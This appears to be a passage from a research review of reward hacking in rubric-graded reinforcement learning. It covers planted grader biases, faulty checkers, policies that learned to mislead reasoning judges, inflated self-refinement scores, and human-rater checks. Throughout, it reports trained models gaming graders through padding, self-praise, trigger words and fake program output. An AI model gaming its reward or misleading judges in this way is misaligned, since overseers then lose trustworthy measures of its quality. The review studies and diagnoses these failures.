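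The scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors. One or two incorrect claims earned a 5, three or four earned a 3, and five or more earned a 1. If an answer triples in length and its claims are equally reliable, it will contain about three times as many errors and its rating will drop. The fall of 0.85 points in factual correctness may therefore reflect length more than accuracy. The number of errors still matters for a patient who might act on any of them, but for a doctor who can recognize them, the added correct information may outweigh them.

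The judge's instructions can change which model wins. Ryu and colleagues retested several of their policies with judging instructions from Rezaei and colleagues. One policy, trained with extra criteria for each prompt, beat the starting model on 20.7% of prompts under the first instructions and 88.6% under the second. Ryu and colleagues didn't retest the policies trained on ordinary rubrics because those had lost so badly the first time. Nobody has yet reported whether judges would still prefer the starting model to those policies under different instructions.

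Model judges usually prefer long answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that on one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a 1.31-place improvement in the judges' rankings. The Scale AI judges preferred the shorter answers despite any such tendency, so they may have been reacting to serious padding, though they may also have been following their instructions.

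Studies of experts have not settled whether direct comparisons or rubrics work better. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers assessed legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. They picked the piece meant to be better 66.9% of the time when comparing two directly, but gave it the higher score only 54.2% of the time when using expert-written rubrics, counting ties as half. A follow-up test linked about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance to length. Without that part, the lawyers would have been right about 56% of the time, hardly more than with the rubrics. Yang and colleagues note that longer legal work may actually be better, since thoroughness takes space. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, adds that the three levels differed in every quality at once, while real answers differ in which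 issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to detect.

Clinicians' overall preferences can also leave out things that matter. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers on separate criteria. In 39% of about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician rated the preferred answer no higher for accuracy than the rejected one, though they rated it lower in only 2.1%. Clinicians therefore often chose between equally accurate answers for other reasons, and the preferred answers tended to be longer.

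A rubric can also improve a grader's comparisons between answers. In *ResearchQA*, experts agreed with one another on at most 84% of choices between answers. GPT-4.1-mini fell 12.7 points short of that when it compared answers directly, and 9.6 points short when it also used a rubric. However, the systems that wrote those answers had not been trained on the rubrics, so the result may not hold for a policy that has learned to satisfy them.

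In the most useful test, clinicians would compare the Scale AI answers without knowing which model wrote each one and without instructions that favor short answers. They would also mark every claim they considered false or dangerous. Researchers could then shorten the trained policy's answers to the length of the starting model's and repeat the comparison, to show whether anything besides length made them worse. For questions from patients, they could also give each answer to ordinary readers and check whether those readers make the right decision, such as when to see a doctor. If the long answers led to better decisions, the rubric would have been the better standard.

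No such test is needed for the answer that repeated its explanation of allergies until it ran out of space. But a modest change in the judging instructions could reverse the closer results, such as the science policy's 37.6% win rate and the judges' 57% preference for the starting model on HealthBench prompts.

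## Experiments that change the grader

When a policy exploits an ordinary grader, it is hard to tell which of the grader's biases was responsible or how the policy would have turned out without that bias. Some researchers have therefore planted a single known bias in the grader, or trained graders that differ in size or in whether they reason before scoring.

### A bonus for a known habit

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which two copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model grade every answer. One applies the rubric and gives a clean score from 0 to 1. The other checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy's reward is

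training score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, 0 if it doesn't)

The clean score also comes from a language model, so it can be wrong. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average. But the clean score never includes the bonus, so the difference between it and the score with the bonus is exactly the reward the policy gets from the planted bias.

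The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset that tests instruction following. For each dataset, they did four runs, planting a different bias in each one. The biases rewarded certain words, warm closing wishes, self-praise, or a rigid three-part format. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned the rewarded habit, and the clean score leveled off or fell while the training score kept rising. The exceptions were closing wishes on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these patterns so rarely on those tasks that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

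To date the start of hacking, they looked for the first step at which the average gap between the training score and the clean score reached a threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and the habit appeared in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%). They did this for all 12 combinations of threshold and minimum share, and took the most common result as the onset.

Every answer with the feature gains exactly 0.5, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers have it. The onset is therefore the step at which a habit becomes common. The clean score may peak somewhat earlier or later. The parentheses in the table give the range of steps across the 12 combinations.

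| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| HealthBench | Warm closing wishes | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |

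### Why some habits spread sooner

The odds ratio measures how closely a feature goes with good answers. The researchers calculated it from the first 60 steps, counting an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5:

odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature ÷ odds that a poor answer has it

If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones have a feature, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

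On each dataset, habits with higher ratios took hold sooner. This makes sense because a habit spreads when answers with the feature outscore other answers, and that lead includes any difference in clean score as well as the bonus. With a bonus of 0.5, the lead is 0.7 if answers with the feature have clean scores 0.2 higher than other answers, but only 0.3 if their clean scores are 0.2 lower, so the habit should spread less than half as fast in the second case.

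Six runs are not much evidence, however, and the timing also depends on how common each habit is at the start. If training multiplied a habit's odds by the same factor at every step, a habit found in 0.1% of answers would take 1.7 times as long to reach 20% as one found in 1%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of starting frequency from that of the odds ratio.

The researchers also repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the pattern held, but their figures don't fully support this. At both bonus sizes, the three-part format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the closing phrases on HealthBench but took hold much later. Differences between the datasets might explain this, but then the odds ratio can't predict timing from one task to another.

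Once a habit had taken hold, it usually spread fast. With the standard bonus, the "feel free" phrases went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. GRPO may explain why a larger bonus made so little difference. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels out the size of the bonus when the answers differ mainly in whether they earn it.

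The researchers attribute the format's slow spread to its difficulty. When they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded every time with the chosen words, 99% of the time with closing wishes, 95% with self-praise, and 66% with the format. Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation, since a model that succeeds two times in three when asked should be able to get well past 30%. VerInstruct prompts also set their own constraints, and a fixed layout may conflict with some of them.

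### What the habits cost

The researchers then tested the trained policies on IFBench, another test of instruction following, and on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words or phrases | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for three-part format | 27.3 | no hacking |
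| Bonus for closing wishes | no hacking | 43.2 |

All six policies that learned a planted habit did worse than the policy trained on the clean score alone, and four did worse than the starting model. The other two kept part of the benefit of training. The policy that learned to end with a friendly wish kept almost none of that benefit, even though the habit seems harmless.

Self-praise took hold last and lowered quality the most on both datasets. Its low odds ratio may explain both results. The habit was more common in poor answers from the start, so it would spread slowly at first and then lower quality as it spread. A developer who stopped training at step 400 would not have seen either of the two most harmful habits take hold.

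Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as its judge, did not detect the damage. The VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean score. The researchers suspect that the judge rewards some of the same habits.

A planted bonus is simpler than most real grader faults. It is always the same size, and at 0.5 it equals half the full range of the clean score. Real biases may be smaller, may depend on the topic, and may reinforce each other. All the runs also used one small policy. The runs show what happens once a grader has a consistent bias of this size, but not how often real graders have one.

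### Errors planted in an exact checker

With arithmetic, the true score is known exactly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in the program that checked the results. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly slowed learning, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

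Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. In *Checking the Checkers*, the policy reached 85.6% correct with an accurate checker. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly," the policy leveled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%. A policy can write "Certainly!" and still work out the sum, but to earn credit for "python" it learned to write something resembling a computer program, followed by an arbitrary number as the supposed output.

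The size of the drop depended on how often the word appeared at the start and on the average advantage of answers containing it. When the checker accepted a trigger only half the time, the advantage was too small for the policy to exploit the trigger. Egashira and colleagues could therefore explain the results by particular errors, but the checker's overall error rate predicted them poorly. Learning leveled off when the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. In another comparison, an asymmetric pattern of errors led to collapse even though it included fewer mistakes than the symmetric pattern.

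By the same reasoning, a rubric grader that wrongly accepts 10% of answers at random may do less harm than one that wrongly accepts 1%, if the answers in that 1% all contain the same sentence and the policy can easily write it.

### Larger graders and graders that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether using a better grader avoids these problems. They had a reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

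The researchers measured the graders' agreement with the reference judge on 738 other examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The fine-tuned graders without reasoning scored between 83 and 88, which suggests they were good substitutes for the reference judge.

These graders worked poorly as substitutes in training. The researchers used them to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Most of the policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own grader, but their scores from the reference judge showed that every policy trained on a grader without reasoning ended up reward hacking. Larger graders let the policies reach a higher peak and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. A KL penalty, which the researchers tried at four strengths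 with the largest grader, did not prevent it either.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that larger models helped, though it used trained reward models instead of graders. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but answer lengths stayed much more stable when it had 72 billion.

Grader size made little difference in the 60-step runs by Zhang and colleagues, but their smallest grader was more than twice as large as Liu and colleagues' largest. Even runs this short showed a warning sign, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 giving higher scores to longer answers and the policy trained with it reaching the length limit more often.

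Liu and colleagues also tested whether rubrics would help. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter grader used it when scoring. The rubrics raised the grader's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 afterward. The policies trained with the rubric-guided grader still learned to hack the reward. However, the grader gave each answer a single overall score, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate verdicts on each criterion would have been harder to exploit.

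Policies trained with graders that reasoned learned to mislead the reference judge instead of answering the request. The researchers had trained these graders, which had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores. During policy training, the reference judge's scores for the policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly to a high level. These scores suggested that reasoning graders had solved the problem, but the researchers discovered the deception when they read the outputs.

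The reference judge was already instructed to penalize answers designed to win a high score, and more specific warnings did not help. A second judge was also vulnerable. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, one of these policies, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6%, ahead of the much more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result also depends on the model being trained.

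### Why agreement on a test set is a poor guide

Liu and colleagues' graders show that agreement can reveal very little about training. In this table, "high scores" are those given by the reference judge, and the researchers found them to be undeserved.

| Grader | Agreement | Outcome of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | hacking |
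| 4 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 85.1 | hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from reference judge | 85.9 | high scores |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from reference judge | 89.3 | high scores |

The grader with the highest agreement led to hacking, while one with lower agreement led to high scores. The two 4-billion-parameter graders differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite outcomes. Agreement better predicted the outcome when the researchers varied only how much the 8-billion-parameter grader reasoned. As its average reasoning grew from 43 to 200 to 982 tokens, its agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the reference judge's scores for the policies also rose.

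Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar mismatch when grading each criterion separately. Most of their graders were probes, simple classifiers trained to estimate the probability that an answer met a criterion from a language model's internal activity rather than its stated verdict. They used GPT-4o's verdicts both to train the probes and to measure the graders' agreement. They used each grader to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, and GPT-4o scored the results.

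| Grader | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Every grader improved on the untrained policy, which scored 0.232. But the probe that agreed best with GPT-4o produced the worst trained policy, while the grader with by far the lowest agreement produced the second-best. The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave too many of the policy's answers nearly full marks. If a grader scores every answer about 0.98, GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from, even if most of the grader's verdicts are correct. This problem is different from reward hacking, but a test of agreement doesn't detect either one.

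The reasons behind a grader's verdicts may also matter. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders that choose the better of two answers, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracy on three standard tests differed by less than a point. The same policy improved when it was trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when it was trained with RRM-32B, although the training score rose in both cases.

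The researchers then examined the graders' explanations. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. A grader correctly picks a kind answer over a clinical one, but gives the kind answer's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write more bullet points. On the three tests, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

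Across the graders tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the trained policies, while the share of choices that were correct for a sound reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. However, there were only a few graders, and the researchers had trained some of them specifically to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the graders' explanations matched them.

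Graders can also become less accurate as the policy's answers change, as in the burn example. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. According to the review, nobody has directly measured how much fixed tests understate exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

Averages also treat all mistakes as equally serious. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some of a reward model's mistakes do no harm in training, and some even help. Accuracy measures that account for this usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

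Accuracy still has some value. Egashira and colleagues cite work on mathematics in which more accurate language-model verifiers tended to produce better policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores were a good guide for best-of-n sampling, where the policy doesn't change. For RLHF, it describes good accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the grader that agreed better with the panel was also harder to exploit.

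A small test on answers from a model before training is a weak basis for choosing between plausible graders. Ryu and colleagues chose their grader from five candidates using 40 answers from the starting model. It had the highest correlation with the reference judgments of any candidate, averaging 0.71 over five kinds of judgment. Their medical policy lost to the starting model on almost every prompt, although the rubrics may have contributed more to this than the grader. A better test would include answers from a policy trained against each candidate. That takes a lot of compute, but even a short trial run could reveal a grader that gives every answer full marks. It could still miss a problem like the one Liu and colleagues found, which took hundreds of training steps to develop.

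### When the reference judge is wrong too

Liu and colleagues' result also limits what we can conclude from a reference judge's scores. Their reference judge gave low scores to policies trained on graders without reasoning, and high scores to policies that had learned to mislead it. Because its observed error was giving too much credit, a drop in its scores is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rise is weaker evidence that answers have improved.

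The graders that copied the reference judge's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses. If so, a policy that learned to exploit the grader would also have learned to exploit the reference judge, without receiving a score from it. This would explain why graders that learned to reason without examples from the judge led to ordinary reward hacking, which the judge could detect. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. But Lai and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge in these experiments, often reached correct verdicts for unsound reasons. On one of their three tests, 38% of its correct choices rested on unsound reasons.

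Using several reference judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites an analysis of nine leading judges whose errors overlapped so much that the group was equivalent to only about two independent votes. The three-judge panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues is therefore safer than a single judge, but probably less safe than three independent judges would be.

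Evidence that doesn't come from a language model is more useful. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o for both training labels and final scores, so their policy could have learned to exploit GPT-4o's preferences. They also tested the best policy on multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, where its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred its answers to the starting model's on 72 of 100 questions. Liu and colleagues needed to read only about 100 of one policy's answers to find the same tactic throughout, although the scores from two judges had not revealed it.

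## Studies with human raters

Reading a sample of answers can expose a trick, as it did for Liu and colleagues. But researchers need systematic ratings from people who don't know which model wrote which answer to measure how much better or worse a policy has become. These ratings are expensive, and researchers often collect them only once, after training, to check that a new method worked.

The best-known exception, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), predates rubric rewards. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They varied how far the policies could move from the starting model and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. A little optimization produced summaries that people liked better, but further optimization made them worse, even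 though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a gold reward model in place of human raters.

Few studies seem to collect human ratings at several points while a policy is trained on rubrics. The closest equivalent comes from an experiment that used a rubric and a grader but involved no training.

### Essays revised for a grader

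In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had a language model revise 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The model acted as both grader and writer, with a separate prompt for each role. The grader scored the essay and suggested improvements, and the writer used this feedback to revise it. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. The researchers ran the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in both roles, then with GPT-4 in both.

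Neither model was trained. Only the text in the prompts changed, and all the pressure toward a higher score came through the feedback.

Both roles had the same written rubric, with four items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style. The grader scored each item from 1 to 10 and then gave an overall score on the same scale.

The researchers also hired 23 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, at $25 an hour. All were native English speakers who had a humanities background or taught a humanities subject, and all had done a trial round on essays of known quality. Three people rated each essay with the same rubric. Nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions, so the raters could not reward an essay for improving on an earlier draft.

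With GPT-3.5, the grader and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the grader scored the revised essays much higher than the raters did. In the last round, the raters' scores fell while the grader's stayed high. With GPT-4, the grader's scores were also too high, but by less, and the raters' scores rose in the later rounds. Two models are too few to show that stronger models are safer in general.

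GPT-3.5 and the human raters agreed closely only on conventions, where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after the first revision or fell in the last few rounds. Most readers share the rules for using commas, but a criterion such as "vivid" gives the grader much more room to accept the wrong thing.

The people and the grader applied the same rubric, so the gap between their scores must come from how they applied it, not from something the rubric omits. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of grader error than most comparisons with human raters, in which people give an overall preference and may care about things the rubric leaves out.

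### The role of shared context

Pan and colleagues also scored the essays with a second copy of the grader, which saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions. For GPT-3.5, this copy's scores stayed close to the human raters' scores, while the copy that took part in the revisions graded too generously, even though both used the same model and rubric.

To find out why, the researchers varied how many earlier rounds each role could see.

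| Rounds the writer saw | Rounds the grader saw | Gap between GPT-3.5's scores and people's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | clear |
| 3 | 3 | larger |
| 1 | 3 | not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | not statistically significant |

The researchers suggest that two copies of one model, given the same history, misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes changes that the grader wrongly takes for improvements. Another possible explanation is that a grader becomes generous when it sees a writer following its advice, but then a grader that saw three rounds should have been generous whatever the writer saw, and it wasn't.

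This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Each combination covered only 23 essays, so the study could have missed a real gap in the mixed settings. The researchers also never paired two different models, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on the same model writing and grading.

The explanation doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, where the grader normally scores each answer without seeing earlier ones. The second copy also worked this way, and its scores stayed close to people's. But the revisions were aimed at the other copy and lasted only five rounds. A policy trained for hundreds of steps has far more chances to find what a grader wrongly accepts, even if the grader doesn't see earlier answers.

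### Rubrics that ranked models above experts

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, describe a case at Meta where the rubrics were mainly at fault. They wanted to train a model to write better prose and first checked whether the usual graders could recognize good writing. They removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from a published computer science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

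In direct comparisons, judges preferred the model's version of the section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 write a prompt for generating a rubric for each missing section. With these rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time.

The rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention. A model could satisfy them by summarizing the whole paper in every section, while the human authors lost points for leaving out details that belonged elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics also favored including more, but length can't be the main cause here, because the model and human sections were about equally long. When there was no length limit, the models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores further.

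Li and colleagues assumed that the published sections were better. This is reasonable for well-written papers, but the human comparisons they report don't test it, because they are between sections written by two models. The figures of 63.5% to 84.6% therefore show that model judges disagree with the assumption, which a reader who shares the judges' taste could also dispute.

### Revising rubrics until the experts won

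The researchers then revised the prompt that generated the rubrics. In each round, another model, Kimi K2.6, saw the current prompt, the average score gap between experts' and models' sections, and the examples in which the expert lost. It then proposed a new prompt to widen the gap in the experts' favor, with instructions to identify real differences in quality and ignore superficial signs of machine writing. A cap on the prompt's length kept Kimi from simply adding requirements.

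This first trial used 52 sections from 13 papers, with eight papers for revising the prompt and five for checking it. On the five held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 over seven rounds for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for sections by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The new rubrics rewarded careful selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

A rubric optimized to separate human writing from model writing could end up measuring human authorship instead of quality. The researchers tested this by comparing sections written by GPT-5.6 with human sections of three levels of quality. On the rubrics, the high-quality human sections scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's, the medium-quality ones 0.95 and the low-quality ones 0.37. All three groups had human authors, so authorship alone can't explain the differences between them. But since even the low-quality human sections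 scored above GPT-5.6's, either GPT-5.6 writes worse sections than weak human authors do, or part of the score rewards signs of human authorship.

### Training on the revised rubrics

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 papers, with a much larger Qwen model as the grader. After the first round of training, they generated new rubrics targeting the trained policy's weaknesses, then trained on both the original and new rubrics. They generated a third set only for testing. GPT-5.6 scored the results on a scale where the published sections get 10.

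| | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round looks like reward hacking. The policy overtook the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, got much worse on the second set, and made no progress on the third. A developer with only the first set would have seen a large improvement. The second round reversed the decline on the second set and raised the score on the third, which had not been used in training.

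The second rubrics also show how narrow each set can be. Seven of the nine other models, including the starting model, scored above 10 on them, so by this standard most models write better than the experts. These rubrics caught faults that the first round of training had produced but were poor at finding faults in models that hadn't been through it. The researchers therefore rank each model by its lowest score on the three sets. The trained policy's lowest score was 9.6, compared with 9.4 for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 5.5, but the policy had trained on two of the three sets.

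The researchers also trained separate policies on two other kinds of writing, for one round each. The score for continuing a story by a human author rose from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than that of every commercial model in the test. The score for writing sections of Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect that the grader used in training was too weak to apply the Wikipedia rubrics well.

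### What the blind readers saw

To check the gains, the researchers compared sections written by the trained policy and the starting model without knowing which was which. For the academic sections, they used their own papers because they considered themselves experts on them. They preferred the trained policy 16 times and the starting model twice. For the stories, where they had no expertise, they favored the trained policy 19 to 1. They report no human comparison for the Wikipedia articles.

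Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote when announcing the work in September 2026 that "we've solved the AI slop problem" ("slop" commonly means poor machine-written text). Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that this claim rested on 38 human judgments.

These few judgments are enough to show a preference. If readers had no preference, a result as lopsided as 16 to 2 would occur about once in 760 tries, and 19 to 1 about once in 25,000. Small samples are much worse at revealing occasional faults. If one section in 20 contained an invented result, a sample of 18 sections would have about a 40% chance of containing none of them.

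A more serious problem is that the raters were the researchers who had developed the method. They report that the starting model lost because it often wrote miniature papers and included unnecessary details, faults that the revised rubrics also penalize. If they knew what the rubrics rewarded, they could sometimes have guessed which model wrote a section, even without labels. They might also care more about these faults than other readers would. Outside experts unfamiliar with the method would provide a better test, even with the same number of comparisons.

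The readers also did not compare the trained policy's writing with the published authors' writing. Their preference shows that the policy writes better than a 27-billion-parameter model without this training, a much weaker claim than its score of 9.6 out of 10 suggests.

Some measurable features of the stories suggest that the policy overshot its target. The researchers counted these features with a program, then trained another version with an extra reward for matching the counts in the human author's text.

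| | Human authors | Starting model | Trained on rubrics | Rubrics and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length (words) | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The starting model wrote shorter sentences than the human authors and used fewer semicolons. Training on the rubrics pushed both well past the human level, perhaps because the grader associated long sentences with literary prose. Long sentences don't necessarily make a story worse, and the readers liked the trained policy's stories. But the rubric score was 8.2 whether or not the program corrected these changes, so a developer could not tell from the score if the sentences kept getting longer.

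### Gains that other raters confirmed

Two studies used raters from outside the research team, or at least a more formal procedure, and both found that training on rubrics helped.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) trained a model to write research plans. For each of several thousand published papers, one language model extracted a research goal and a list of criteria that a good plan must meet, and another selected the 10 best criteria as the rubric. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received only the goal. The grader, a frozen copy of the same model, also received the rubric.

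Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours assessing the results. They preferred the trained policy's plans to the starting model's for 70% of the research goals (p < 0.01). They judged the trained policy's plans sounder, more likely to lead to good outcomes, and more useful to a graduate student. They also approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. For medical research and other sciences, the evidence of improvement comes from panels of models.

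The experts judged plans that nobody had carried out. Experienced researchers can often spot a flawed design in advance, but a convincing plan can still fail in the laboratory. The study therefore shows that the policy got better at writing plans that experts approve of, which is close to the rubrics' purpose.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a mixed reward. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a Qwen model judged whether an answer met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The Qwen model also gave the answer an overall score, and programs checked requirements such as word counts. The weight of the overall score fell steadily to zero over about 800 training steps.

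The researchers tested one of their policies on 150 prompts for creative writing, practical writing and general requests. Three ordinary users, recruited internally and unpaid, compared its answers with the starting model's, and four language models judged the same pairs. Both groups could call a tie, and the researchers used each group's majority verdict.

| Judges | Trained policy better | Tie | Starting model better |
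|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Four language models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

The human raters favored the trained policy less often than the models did, mainly because they had more ties. When a majority of the raters had a preference, they chose the trained policy 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the models. The models therefore overestimated how often the answers differed noticeably, but they were not wrong about which policy was better. The three raters' individual results were fairly similar, with the trained policy winning between 45.3% and 54.7% of comparisons.

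Weng and colleagues call their human evaluation a diagnostic check, not a definitive evaluation. Ordinary users can judge whether a story is coherent or a request has been followed, but they may miss factual errors in a fluent answer. The raters also compared only two policies. On WritingBench, which GPT-4.1 judges, the same starting model scored 58.7 when trained on a Skywork reward model, compared with 59.3 for the mixed reward and 57.9 for rubrics alone. The human ratings therefore support training with the mixed reward over no training, but they don't show that rubrics caused the gain or that a reward model would have done worse.

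Human raters have also favored a reward model's choices when no model was trained on its scores. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a reward model for writing quality picked the best of several revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers preferred its choices 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. Larger score differences were therefore a more reliable sign of quality, but training a model to raise these scores could weaken that relationship.

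### Differences from the failed runs

In the training studies by Li, Goel and Weng and their colleagues, people preferred the trained policy every time. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judges were language models, and they usually preferred the starting model. These results don't establish that the training method caused the difference, because the studies differed in both their judges and their training methods. Clinicians might have liked the long medical answers better than the language models did.

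Published studies with human ratings are also likely to contain a higher proportion of successes than ordinary training does, because researchers who propose a method have more reason to pay for ratings when the automated results look good than when a run has visibly failed. Goel and colleagues say they saved their experts for the final evaluation because of the cost and delay.

One difference in method that could still be important is control over length. Goel and colleagues noticed in early experiments that plans were growing much longer, both because a longer plan meets more criteria and because model graders favor length. They did not limit the length of the policy's reasoning but penalized any final plan above a strict limit. Li and colleagues told their policy how long each section should be. The medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study nearly tripled in length, and padding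 was one of their most obvious faults.

The rewards also treat faults differently. For each criterion, Goel and colleagues had the grader check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether it was specific, well justified, affordable and free of overlooked flaws. If that part broke any guideline, the plan got no credit for the criterion. Flaws in three parts of a plan could therefore reduce its score on three criteria, whereas a single criterion that forbids errors would penalize them only once. Early in training, the overall score used by Weng and colleagues may have had a similar effect, because it let the grader lower the reward for problems that no criterion mentioned. They also instructed GPT-5 to avoid writing rubric criteria that a policy could meet with keywords, templates or extra length.

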